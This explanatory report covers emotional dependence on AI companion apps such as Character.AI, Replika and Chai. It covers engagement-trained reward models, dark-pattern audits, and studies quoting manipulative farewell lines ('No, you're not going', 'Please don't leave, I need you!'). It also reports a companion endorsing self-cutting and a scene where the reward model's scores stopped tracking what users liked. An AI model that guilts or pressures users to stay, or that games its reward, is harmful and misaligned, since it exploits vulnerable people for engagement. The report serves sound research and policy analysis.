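# Safeguards against emotional dependence in AI companion apps: Character.AI, Replika and similar services

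## Companion apps and emotional dependence

A companion app is a service built and marketed for ongoing personal relationships or role-play with an artificial character. The user types or speaks, and a language model, software trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, supplies the character's replies. The character may be a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a figure from a favourite story. Character.AI and Replika are the best-known services. Their owners earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, which all tend to grow when users keep coming back. Most users presumably return because they enjoy it, but some find it hard to stop. Parents, regulators and state attorneys general have pressed the companies to protect these users, but it is unclear whether a company that sells companionship can afford to train its models against dependence.

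People also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, but companion apps are sold specifically for companionship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) selected apps by how they market themselves, and quotes store descriptions that promise "support, companionship, solace" or a "romantic partner or mentor". Customisation also sets them apart, since users can choose a character's looks, gender, age and back story, and in some apps even its "thoughts". The number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to counts cited in the paper.

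### The services and their users

Character.AI, run by the Californian company Character Technologies, hosts characters that users write for themselves and each other. A user gives a character a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour, and can then make it public. Users can talk to the characters by text, voice message or call, according to *Character.AI*, a guide page from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Many characters draw on fiction or celebrities, and many are romantic. In *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, Dupré (2026) gives "Cold Mafia Husband" as an example of a popular one.

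In the newest figures for Character.AI's audience, given in a sworn declaration to a bankruptcy court in October 2026, chief executive Colin Adams reported about 12 million monthly active users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). Nine months earlier, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) had written of more than 20 million monthly users. The two numbers come from different sources, so the gap does not necessarily mean that use collapsed. Rijo also points out that Adams did not say whether the new figures date from before or after the company stopped open-ended chat (free back-and-forth conversation with a character) for minors. Minors were a sizeable group, with state attorneys general counting 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces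 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

Replika, launched in 2017 by the San Francisco company Luka, instead gives each user a single persistent companion to design. The companion appears as an animated figure in its own room and keeps a "diary". Rauh and colleagues observe that the diary strengthens the illusion that the companion carries on living while the app is closed. According to eSafety's *Replika*, the companion's displayed mood depends on what the user writes, how often they write, and how many gifts or coins they buy for it. A paid subscription lets the user change the relationship to a romantic one. Replika advertises more than 42 million users worldwide, but its active audience is far smaller because that running total includes people who left years ago. In July 2023 the company claimed 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers, according to *Stigma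 of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023).

Like Replika, Nomi focuses on one relationship, though subscribers can create more companions. It has no games, levels or shops. Rauh and colleagues narrowed a list of over 130 apps to customisable relationship apps, and Nomi was among the five of these with the most users. Talkie is closer to Character.AI. Its owner is the Chinese developer MiniMax, which also runs a sister app called Xingye, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. MiniMax reported an average of 27.6 million monthly users for the first nine months of 2025, but that figure covers all its products, including video and audio tools, so Talkie's own audience must be smaller. Chai, which also offers many characters, drew attention in 2023 after reports that one of its chatbots had encouraged a man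 to end his life.

### How a model acquires its manner

The companies behind these services shape how a character talks mostly through post-training, which follows the language model's first stage of training. In that first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, which leaves it able to imitate almost any kind of speaker. Post-training gives it settled habits, such as warmth, brevity or a refusal to discuss certain subjects. Developers often use a reward model, a second model that learns to score replies. It may learn to predict which of two replies paid raters would choose, or what users do after a reply. The developers then use its scores to adjust the chat model so that high-scoring replies become more likely, or to pick the best of several candidate replies before the user sees one. If a user writes that it is time for bed, a reward model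 trained on the choices of raters who value the user's rest will probably score a plain good-night highest, while one trained on the length of conversations may give a higher score to a plea for ten more minutes. Adjusting the chat model to these scores reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour its developers never meant to encourage.

### Attachment, dependence and separation distress

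Attachment is an emotional bond with an AI character, which may be harmless or harmful. Emotional dependence is narrower. It means reliance on a character that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces sleep, work or other people. Separation distress is the sadness or anxiety a user feels when a conversation ends or access is lost. It can accompany dependence, but a user who is sad to lose access to a character for a week and otherwise lives as before is attached but not dependent.

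According to Replika's *Press & Research* page, its chief executive, Dmytro Klochko, recently talked with his Replika companion, Lisa, about Fleetwood Mac's album *Rumours* for a few hours straight, then went out and got the record. The story suggests at least a mild bond, but nothing in it suggests dependence, since he ended the conversation and went out. It would look more like dependence if he had cancelled dinner with friends to keep talking, or tried for weeks to cut down and failed. Klochko's job is to sell Replika, so his anecdote is no guide to how often things go this well.

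Companies can easily measure hours of use, but hours alone do not distinguish an attached user from a dependent one. That requires knowing what that time replaced in the user's life and whether the user has tried to cut back.

### Who uses companions, and how they fare

AI companion use is common among American teenagers. Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, conducted by Robb and Mann for the nonprofit Common Sense Media. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. A third used companions for social purposes such as friendship, romance or conversation practice, and as many as one in three had discussed an important matter with an AI companion instead of a person. That last figure comes closest to measuring whether companions displace human contact, but it doesn't distinguish teenagers who did this once from those who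 do it every night.

The most detailed evidence on adults comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also shared chat histories containing 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, rather than entertainment, productivity or curiosity. Yet 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they used most, and 92.9% of those who shared their chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Much companionship use evidently comes from people who give another main reason, such as entertainment, so a safeguard that relied on users to state their purpose would miss most of it.

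All the personal traits in that analysis together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for companionship. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main use and more willing to confide in chatbots, but the effect was small. Single people were, if anything, slightly less likely than people with partners to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

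Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. In the survey data, more intense use was associated with higher well-being (a regression coefficient of 0.27), which fits poorly with the view that heavy use is harmful in itself. The intensity measure combined time spent, the number of chatbots and the user's feeling of connection to them. At a given level of intensity, however, users who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (a coefficient of −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.25). This is the study's most robust result, because the association was also negative when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions or from the chats themselves.

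The negative link was also stronger among people who used chatbots intensely and among people who disclosed more to them. These two findings deserve less weight because they were statistically significant only when the researchers defined companionship by the multiple-choice answer, which about 133 participants gave.

Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence that AI companions make up for missing friends and found none. Users with small social networks reported lower well-being than those with larger ones, and the difference was about the same whether or not they came for companionship.

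There is much less evidence about who becomes dependent, because the study measured intensity and disclosure but had no scale for dependence. In open-ended answers, many users said chatbots gave them emotional support and relieved their loneliness, while others complained of excessive use, emotional dependence and withdrawal from people. The chats give some idea of who might be most exposed. Among conversations in which users disclosed the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents who had called them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". Someone in that position would probably find a character harder to give up than someone who came for a mafia romance, but a one-time survey cannot confirm this.

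The survey by Zhang and colleagues cannot show that companionship use lowers well-being, because it compared different people with each other rather than the same people with and without the app. The correlation would look the same if unhappy people sought out characters, or if something else, such as a divorce or an illness, made people both unhappy and eager for company. It could even hide a benefit. If an app slightly lifted every user's mood, people who chose it for companionship could still score below other users if they had felt worse to begin with.

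In a second set of models, Zhang and colleagues added the size of the user's close social network and left out intensity, and the coefficient for companionship shrank from −0.48 to −0.22, barely distinguishable from zero. They made both changes at once, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. An estimate that halves with different controls is weak evidence that companions are either harmful or safe. Following the same users for months, or randomly assigning people to use chatbots for companionship or for something else, would give better evidence, and Zhang and colleagues call for both. They also recruited only adults who were still using the service, so the study excludes minors and people who had already quit, two groups that matter a great deal here.

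### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- February 2023: Luka removes erotic role-play from Replika.
- October 2024: The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user who died by suicide, sues Character.AI, the first of several family lawsuits that Dupré describes.
- 9 December 2024: A lawsuit in Texas names Character.AI, its founders and Google, as Rijo records.
- April 2025: Italy's data protection authority fines Luka about €5 million over data handling and age verification, according to NeuronFeed's *What Replika Is*.
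- August 2025: State attorneys general warn AI companies about chatbots and children, in a letter from the National Association of Attorneys General (2025).
- 25 November 2025: Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s takes effect, by eSafety's account.
- 8 January 2026: The Kentucky Attorney General sues Character.AI.
- Early 2026: Character.AI settles the family lawsuits for an undisclosed sum, as Dupré reports.
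- 12 October 2026: Character.AI files for bankruptcy and announces it in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).
- 14 October 2026: Attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out conditions for any sale, as Rijo reports.
- 2 December 2026: Character.AI names a buyer for its platform, at over $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), with a court hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

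## How companion apps are trained and designed to keep people talking

Most companion companies keep their training methods private. Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, is an exception. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a Chai system that ran on GPT-J, a small open model the company has long since replaced. The paper is still useful because it covers every step from a user's tap on the screen to a change in what characters say, and because newer systems use some of the same signals.

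### Chai's reward model

Chai's researchers wanted entertaining conversations. They assumed that people who enjoy a chat will keep it going and come back for more, so they set out to predict those behaviours. Paying raters to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, whereas user behaviour cost nothing to collect. They turned it into labels of 1 (engaging) or 0 (not engaging) in three ways:

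- Continuation: a reply scores 1 if the user sends at least a set number of further messages. In the simplest version one message is enough, so only the last reply of each conversation scores 0.
- No retry: a reply scores 0 if the user presses the button that asks for a different one, and 1 otherwise.
- Star rating: Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply scores 1 if it reaches a chosen number of stars.

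The researchers had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, and a record of what the user did next. For the reward model they adapted GPT-2, an older language model much smaller than the chatbot itself. Given the recent conversation h and a candidate reply r, it learned to estimate

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h),

which is the probability that the reply would earn a label y of 1. With the simplest continuation label, this is just the chance that the user writes back.

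Chai had trained the chatbot further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Developers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of drafts. It didn't change the chatbot's parameters, so the gains came entirely from choosing among replies the chatbot might have given anyway. Chai stayed with four drafts. Sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but each doubling of the drafts also doubled the cost of running the chatbot, and one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

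Users could still talk to any character they liked. According to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), a character on Chai consisted largely of keywords, such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", that shaped the model's replies. One reward model could therefore influence how thousands of characters talked.

In live tests, Chai randomly gave some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the same chatbot without it. The researchers measured conversation length as the average number of messages a user sent per session. With 12 million training examples, the continuation label lengthened conversations by 50.9% in a test of about twelve hours, compared with 20.6% for the no-retry label. Star ratings lengthened them by less than 10%, perhaps because 84% of ratings were four stars and so carried little information. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage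 points to the gain.

A separate thirty-day test on new users also measured retention, defined as the share of users who chatted on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The table shows changes relative to users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
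| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The no-retry label raised retention twice as much while barely lengthening conversations. Combining the two gave the highest retention, although the margins of error (about 4.5 points either way) overlap with those for no-retry alone. These results suggest that a company could keep most of the extra retention without most of the extra conversation.

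It is less clear why users came back more. People may return more readily to a chatbot that annoys them less, but the no-retry model didn't reduce retries any more than the continuation model did. The paper is also a rough draft in places, with "X%" where a result should be. Chai nonetheless promoted the method on its blog as "directly improving user retention by over 30%".

### How an engagement signal can reward dependence

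These labels favour dependence whether or not anyone at Chai wanted dependent users. The continuation label doesn't record why a user left, so it always counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a brother, and the character suggests phoning the brother. If the user closes the app to make the call, the suggestion scores 0, whereas asking for another story about the brother would score 1 if the user stayed to tell it. A reward model trained on millions of these examples will tend to give lower scores to replies that make leaving easy.

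Novels contain many lovers who beg each other to stay, so a chatbot trained on them will occasionally produce similar lines without any developer writing one. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot drafts several replies, and the app sends the one that a reward model scores highest. If there are four drafts, only one has to be clingy for the app to be able to send a clingy reply. If the reward model has learned that such replies keep users talking, the app will send them more often than if it picked drafts at random.

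Heavy users also have an outsized influence on the training data. Chai's dataset contains one example for every chatbot reply, so someone who exchanges 300 messages in an evening supplies thirty times as many examples as someone who exchanges ten. Unless developers correct for this, the reward model mainly learns what keeps the heaviest users talking, who presumably include many of the dependent ones. Retention metrics have a similar flaw, since they count a user who returns on day thirty as a success whether that user enjoys the stories or has tried to quit twice.

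The argument so far is about incentives. Chai counted messages and return visits, which are no better than hours of use at distinguishing dependence from enjoyment. Some chats were probably longer because they were better. Chai's tests are strong evidence that relying on an easily collected signal can greatly increase use, but they don't measure how much of that increase was dependence.

### Engagement training since 2023

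Chai kept the reward model and changed the chatbots behind it. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that picks one of three small chat models at random for each reply, then uses a reward model to select among that model's drafts. In a thirty-day live test, the blend beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both time spent and user retention, with about a twentieth of the computation. The paper's outline of how companies build such chatbots includes "using user engagement as a proxy for response quality", the assumption that causes the problem with the brother's phone call.

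By 2025 Chai was blending models of 24 billion parameters each, and in a funding announcement it credited the blend with over 60% more engagement than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chai also said that the average session grew from 60 to 90 minutes after January 2024, longer than on YouTube or Instagram, that daily users rose from 800,000 to 2 million, and that annualised revenue rose from $20 million to $40 million. These are the company's own promotional figures, and better models are only one possible cause of the growth. But they show what Chai prioritises, as does its *Applied Research* page, which lists "monetization and engagement" as metrics that rise only when the company improves its AI.

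*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of engagement training. It describes 15 successive versions of a chat model, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, for the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Those are general social networks rather than companion apps, but the paper compares the product with Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and Replika. For each version, the team sampled recent conversations, trained reward models, used them to retrain the chat model and tested the result on live users. Meta therefore changed the chat model itself, whereas Chai in 2023 only filtered its model's output.

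Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared alternative replies and chose the more engaging one. The team found user behaviour too noisy to serve as the main signal. It tried five behavioural signals, including heart reactions and written feedback, and kept two for selecting training examples. These were the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. The second closely resembles Chai's continuation label and has the same weakness, since it counts against the last reply even when the user leaves for an unrelated reason, such as to eat dinner.

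Meta tested each new version of its AI characters for seven days on randomly chosen users. It measured engagement "breadth", roughly the share of days on which people used the characters, and "depth", the amount of use among those who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Version 12 was the exception. Breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored the new version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, it scored them higher in only 43.7%. The chat model had become very good at producing high-scoring replies, but the scores no longer tracked what users liked. Meta has since treated it as a warning sign when a new version scores higher in more than 65% of comparisons.

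That rule limits how hard Meta optimises, but its purpose is to protect engagement. Meta also ran safety filters and had testers try to provoke bad behaviour before each release. But none of the response measures that Nie and colleagues list as most significant concerns dependence. They cover things such as length, emoji, preachiness and needless refusals. A seven-day test would also be unlikely to detect dependence. The papers from Chai and Meta do not show how closely Character.AI and Replika follow the same methods.

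### Levels, rewards and reminders

A companion app's interface can also give users reasons to return. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined the interfaces of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script in each app over three rounds, first signing up and creating a character, then exploring the menus without paying, and finally buying in-app currency and a subscription before cancelling. The team also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Two researchers independently annotated recordings of the second and third rounds, then compared notes.

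The researchers looked for dark patterns, which they define as designs that manipulate a user's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer meant to. They recorded 276, of which 87 involved how the apps presented information, 100 involved how the apps presented choices, and 89 were of other kinds. The apps had similar totals, ranging from 50 for Nomi to 63 for Replika.

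Many of these patterns are aimed more at making money than at building attachment. More than half of the patterns involving choices were layouts that made one option more prominent, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a small X. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert every time the user opens a chat, which is annoying but unlikely to cause dependence.

Other features encourage a daily habit. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, and Linky does so on its subscription page. The apps without daily rewards prompt regular visits through notifications or characters that express worry when the user has been away. Linky also sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive.

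Some features tie this habit to the relationship with the companion. Replika, Linky and Paradot track the relationship in levels, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". In Paradot, the user moves up a level by earning "relationship points". A user who wants to cut down therefore has to give up progress as well as the character's company. Replika also shows the companion's figure behind its subscription screens, and the companion responds warmly when the user buys something for it.

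The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel "our chats". HiWaifu's tried to make the user feel a little guilty, then walked away. These are single replies, so they can't be used to rank the apps.

The audit is better evidence of what the apps contain than of how they affect people. Its count gives an oversized button the same weight as a relationship level, and the annotators disagreed about 12% of the "other" patterns, twice the average rate. A short walk-through also misses features that appear only after months of use. Reformers may face more resistance if they tone down humanlike features, which many customers like, than if they remove misleading price screens. Among the Google app store reviews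 most relevant to humanlike design, favourable comments outnumbered hostile ones, and one user praised Nomi as a companion "who feels like a real person in real time".

### Manipulative goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2026) is a much more systematic study of what happens when users try to leave. The researchers audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellness app Flourish, holding 200 short conversations on each. After four exchanges, they said goodbye with a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two people classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

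Across five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called the overall number "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". Press coverage of an earlier version of the study, such as Tangermann's *Dark Pattern Trap*, gave 43%, which the researchers have since revised.

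Chai's low rate does not fit a simple explanation in which engagement rewards produce clingy characters, because Chai's engagement training is publicly documented in more detail than that of the other four companies. However, the comparison between apps is imperfect. The researchers tested Chai through a software interface rather than the app, and on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI they chose popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be possessive. They leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. Flourish's record suggests that manipulative goodbyes are avoidable.

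To test whether such replies keep people talking, the team built a companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye on a fictional companion app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how inclined they would be to stop using it. The table shows the average results from both experiments.

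| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Extra seconds in chat | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
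| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. Replies that appealed to fear of missing out had the largest effect, increasing messages more than 14-fold. The increase is so large in relative terms because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral farewell. These replies added only three to four messages and less than a minute and a half to the chat.

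Many of the extra messages were renewed attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the participant said again that they were leaving. Participants were often polite. After Jessie grabbed one by the arm in the chat, the participant offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

Participants also rated how they felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because people wrote a quick objection before leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. But fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar companion is a poor test of guilt, and someone who has talked to the same one every night for a year might well react differently.

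A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the fear-of-missing-out line worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The line evidently works without an emotional bond, so its success in these experiments does not show that participants had become attached, let alone dependent. It matters for dependence because someone who already struggles to stop may see it every time they try to log off.

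The risk to the company depends on the tactic. Restraint and emotional neglect raised people's intention to quit by more than 20 points. They also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think that its maker deserved a lawsuit. The fear-of-missing-out line raised none of these measures. De Freitas also reports that curiosity had less effect on people who perceived the reply as manipulative, so the hook probably works best when people take it for ordinary chat. People were reacting to a single message, so these results don't show whether manipulation benefits a company over months of real use. But a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have little reason to remove the most effective line in the table.

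## Replika's removal of erotic role-play and its effect on attached users

In early February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app worldwide without warning. Many subscribers had treated the role-play as part of a romantic relationship with their companion. Users mourned in public for weeks, and in late March the company let people with older accounts restore their former companions.

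### The Italian order and the new filter

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Journalists had tested Replika and reported risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, notes that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who told the chatbot they were under age. The regulator also worried that an app sold as a way to improve mood could be riskier for fragile users. The order took effect immediately and gave Luka 20 days to report back. It did not require Luka to remove sexual content for adults.

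Within days, however, users in every country were reporting that erotic role-play had gone, according to The Conversation. Vice reported that companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject", and some no longer seemed to remember who their users were. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* adds that the filter sometimes reacted to non-sexual affection. Luka published no patch notes, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Eugenia Kuyda, its founder and chief executive at the time, mentioned "additional safety measures and filters" on Reddit but did not explain what they did.

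Kuyda denied that the Italian order or investor pressure had caused the change. She said she wanted to set safety standards and draw the line at "PG-13 romance" (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). She also said that Luka had been working on the filter long before the order. Even if that is true, the timing makes it hard to believe that the order had no influence, and De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treat the removal as a response to it in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Luka also had other reasons to act. In January, Vice had reported that companions were making unwanted sexual advances, and one user said his companion had tried to role-play a rape scene after he told it to stop.

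Many users felt cheated because Luka had run advertisements promising "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company leaned into sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured people with promises of sex. She said that users began turning their companions into romantic partners around 2018, and that Luka considered limiting this but decided against it after users said it eased their loneliness.

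### Users' grief and the partial restoration

Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker, had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and had marked the two of them as "married" in the app. Although he blamed a code update for her coldness after the change, he called her "a shell of her former self" and told Tong that "what breaks my heart is that she knows it". He felt isolated because he did not know how to tell people around him what he was grieving for. On a forum he met a woman who had lost her companion in the same way, and they began to role-play together by text.

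Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. The change apparently also upset people who had never used the app for sex. TheGamer quotes a forum user who had to take the app away from their non-verbal autistic daughter, who had always used it with filters on, because she "misses her friend". This is a single unverified post, but it fits other complaints that companions had also changed in ordinary conversation.

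On 24 March, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the old version of their companion, including erotic role-play. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". A week later, Luka told the Garante that it had limited sexual conversation to people who were already users on 1 February. Newer users did not lose anything through this restriction because they had never had an unfiltered companion.

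### Measuring the loss

De Freitas, Castelo and their colleagues ran five studies on how attached Replika's users were and how the update affected them.

In the first study, 101 users recruited from Replika forums rated eight relationships for closeness, satisfaction and support. They rated Replika above a close friend, a colleague, a favourite app and a favourite brand on all three measures. Only a close family member scored higher. In the second, 120 users imagined that various things they cared about had ceased to exist, and rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn each one. Replika averaged 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, so the difference was in how much they would mourn.

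These figures come from members of forums about their companions, who are probably more attached than the average user. The first group also felt no closer to their colleagues than to apps and brands. However, a sudden change is likely to hurt these users most.

The third study examined the update itself, using language models to classify the emotions in 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 people from January and February 2023. The table compares posts before and after 3 February.

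| Posts in Replika forums | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points. It barely moved over the same dates in 2022, and it fell slightly after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether.

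The rise in posts about mental health is harder to interpret. Their share rose fivefold, but from only four posts, and the study did not track whether individual users' health got worse. People in distress had a new reason to post, while users who didn't mind the filter had little. The dividing date was also the day news of the Italian order broke, so some posters may have feared that the whole service would close. Part of the anger also seems to have been about money, judging by the refund figures. De Freitas and colleagues accept that the study cannot prove causation, but it is still good evidence that many people were grieving over their companions.

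### What makes a change feel like a loss

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity", meaning that users no longer believed they were talking to the same companion. To test this, they asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Half were told that the companion stayed the same, and the rest that it lost interest in deep conversation and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Some participants in each group also read that they could return to the old version. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a scale of 0 to 100.

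| Imagined update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

People expected to mourn far more when the companion became cold, and statistical analysis linked much of this effect to the feeling that it was no longer the same companion. The option to go back to the earlier version reduced expected mourning by less than a quarter. When the companion had not changed, the option slightly increased expected mourning, perhaps because it led people to suspect a hidden difference.

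A final experiment with 302 users tested reactions to improvements. Expected mourning averaged 14 when the companion stayed the same, 21 when it became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could talk to thousands more people at once and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last version was technically more capable. An update can therefore upset people without removing any feature if it changes how they see the relationship.

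Both experiments asked participants to imagine an update, and people often predict their own feelings badly. The cold companion also changed personality and rejected the user at the same time, though a safeguard could do one without the other. A character that stays warm while encouraging someone to go to bed might cause much less grief. None of the five studies compared a sudden change with a gradual one, or with one the company announced in advance.

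### Why a sudden safeguard can backfire

Replika's filter changed characters that users already loved. Users know a companion by how it replies, which they may have shaped over several years through their messages and reactions. When a company adds a filter, those replies can change overnight, even in the middle of a conversation. The company sees a refusal as a rule, but the user feels rejected by the character. The most attached users suffer most, and they include many of the vulnerable people whom a safeguard is supposed to protect.

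Luka introduced the filter to make sexual content safer, not to reduce dependence, so the episode is an imperfect test of dependence safeguards. But a company that suddenly made its characters less affectionate, or blocked conversation completely as Character.AI later did for minors, would risk the same reaction. The distress can also start before anyone benefits. Some Replika users may have been better off by the summer, but the data from February could not show this, and nobody measured whether users slept better or saw more of their friends after the filter arrived.

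Restoring the old companions ended the loss for many people, but it also returned the features that Luka had judged unsafe to the users with the longest relationships, while the new limits applied to people who had not yet formed a bond. Limiting new users first is probably still better, because a limit that is in place from the first conversation cannot take away a relationship. Existing users can be offered notice, a gradual change or help with reducing their use. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that companies test whether users still recognise a companion after an update, and keep earlier versions available.

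The effect on Luka's business is unclear. Luka told Tong in March 2023 that it had 250,000 paying subscribers, and Kahn reported that it claimed 500,000 that July. If both numbers are accurate, the uproar did not ruin the company. But Luka restored erotic role-play for older accounts between those dates, so the growth does not show that it could have kept the filter for everyone without serious harm to its business.

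### Research on dependence among Replika users

Separation distress alone does not prove dependence. The main evidence for dependence is what users have written or told researchers. *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed mental-health harms from emotional dependence on Replika. De Freitas and colleagues cite it among studies warning that people may come to rely on a companion for emotional stability and feel worse when it changes or disappears.

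They also criticise this research as anecdotal. Like the survey by Zhang and colleagues, it cannot show whether companions make people unhappy or unhappy people seek out companions. The criticism is fair, but a user's account can still show how harm happens. Scientific American describes a study of users' posts in which many people praised Replika for supporting them and listening without judgement. But when one user asked whether to cut themselves with a razor, the companion said they should. A user who relies on a companion in a crisis is more exposed to such a reply than someone who treats it as a game.

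*AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which users became attached to Replika companions in as little as two weeks. The companions gave "presents" and started conversations about confessing love. Companies may therefore have very little time to introduce limits before users bond with a character.

### Age checks, crisis filters and relationship settings

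The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* summarises letters in which Luka described its new safeguards. New users had to give a date of birth showing they were at least 18. Those who failed had to wait 24 hours before trying again, which Luka enforced using their account details and a browser cookie. If a user later wrote that they were under 18, the app asked for their date of birth again. None of these checks required proof of age, and a teenager could presumably get past them with a false birthday, or a new email address and another browser.

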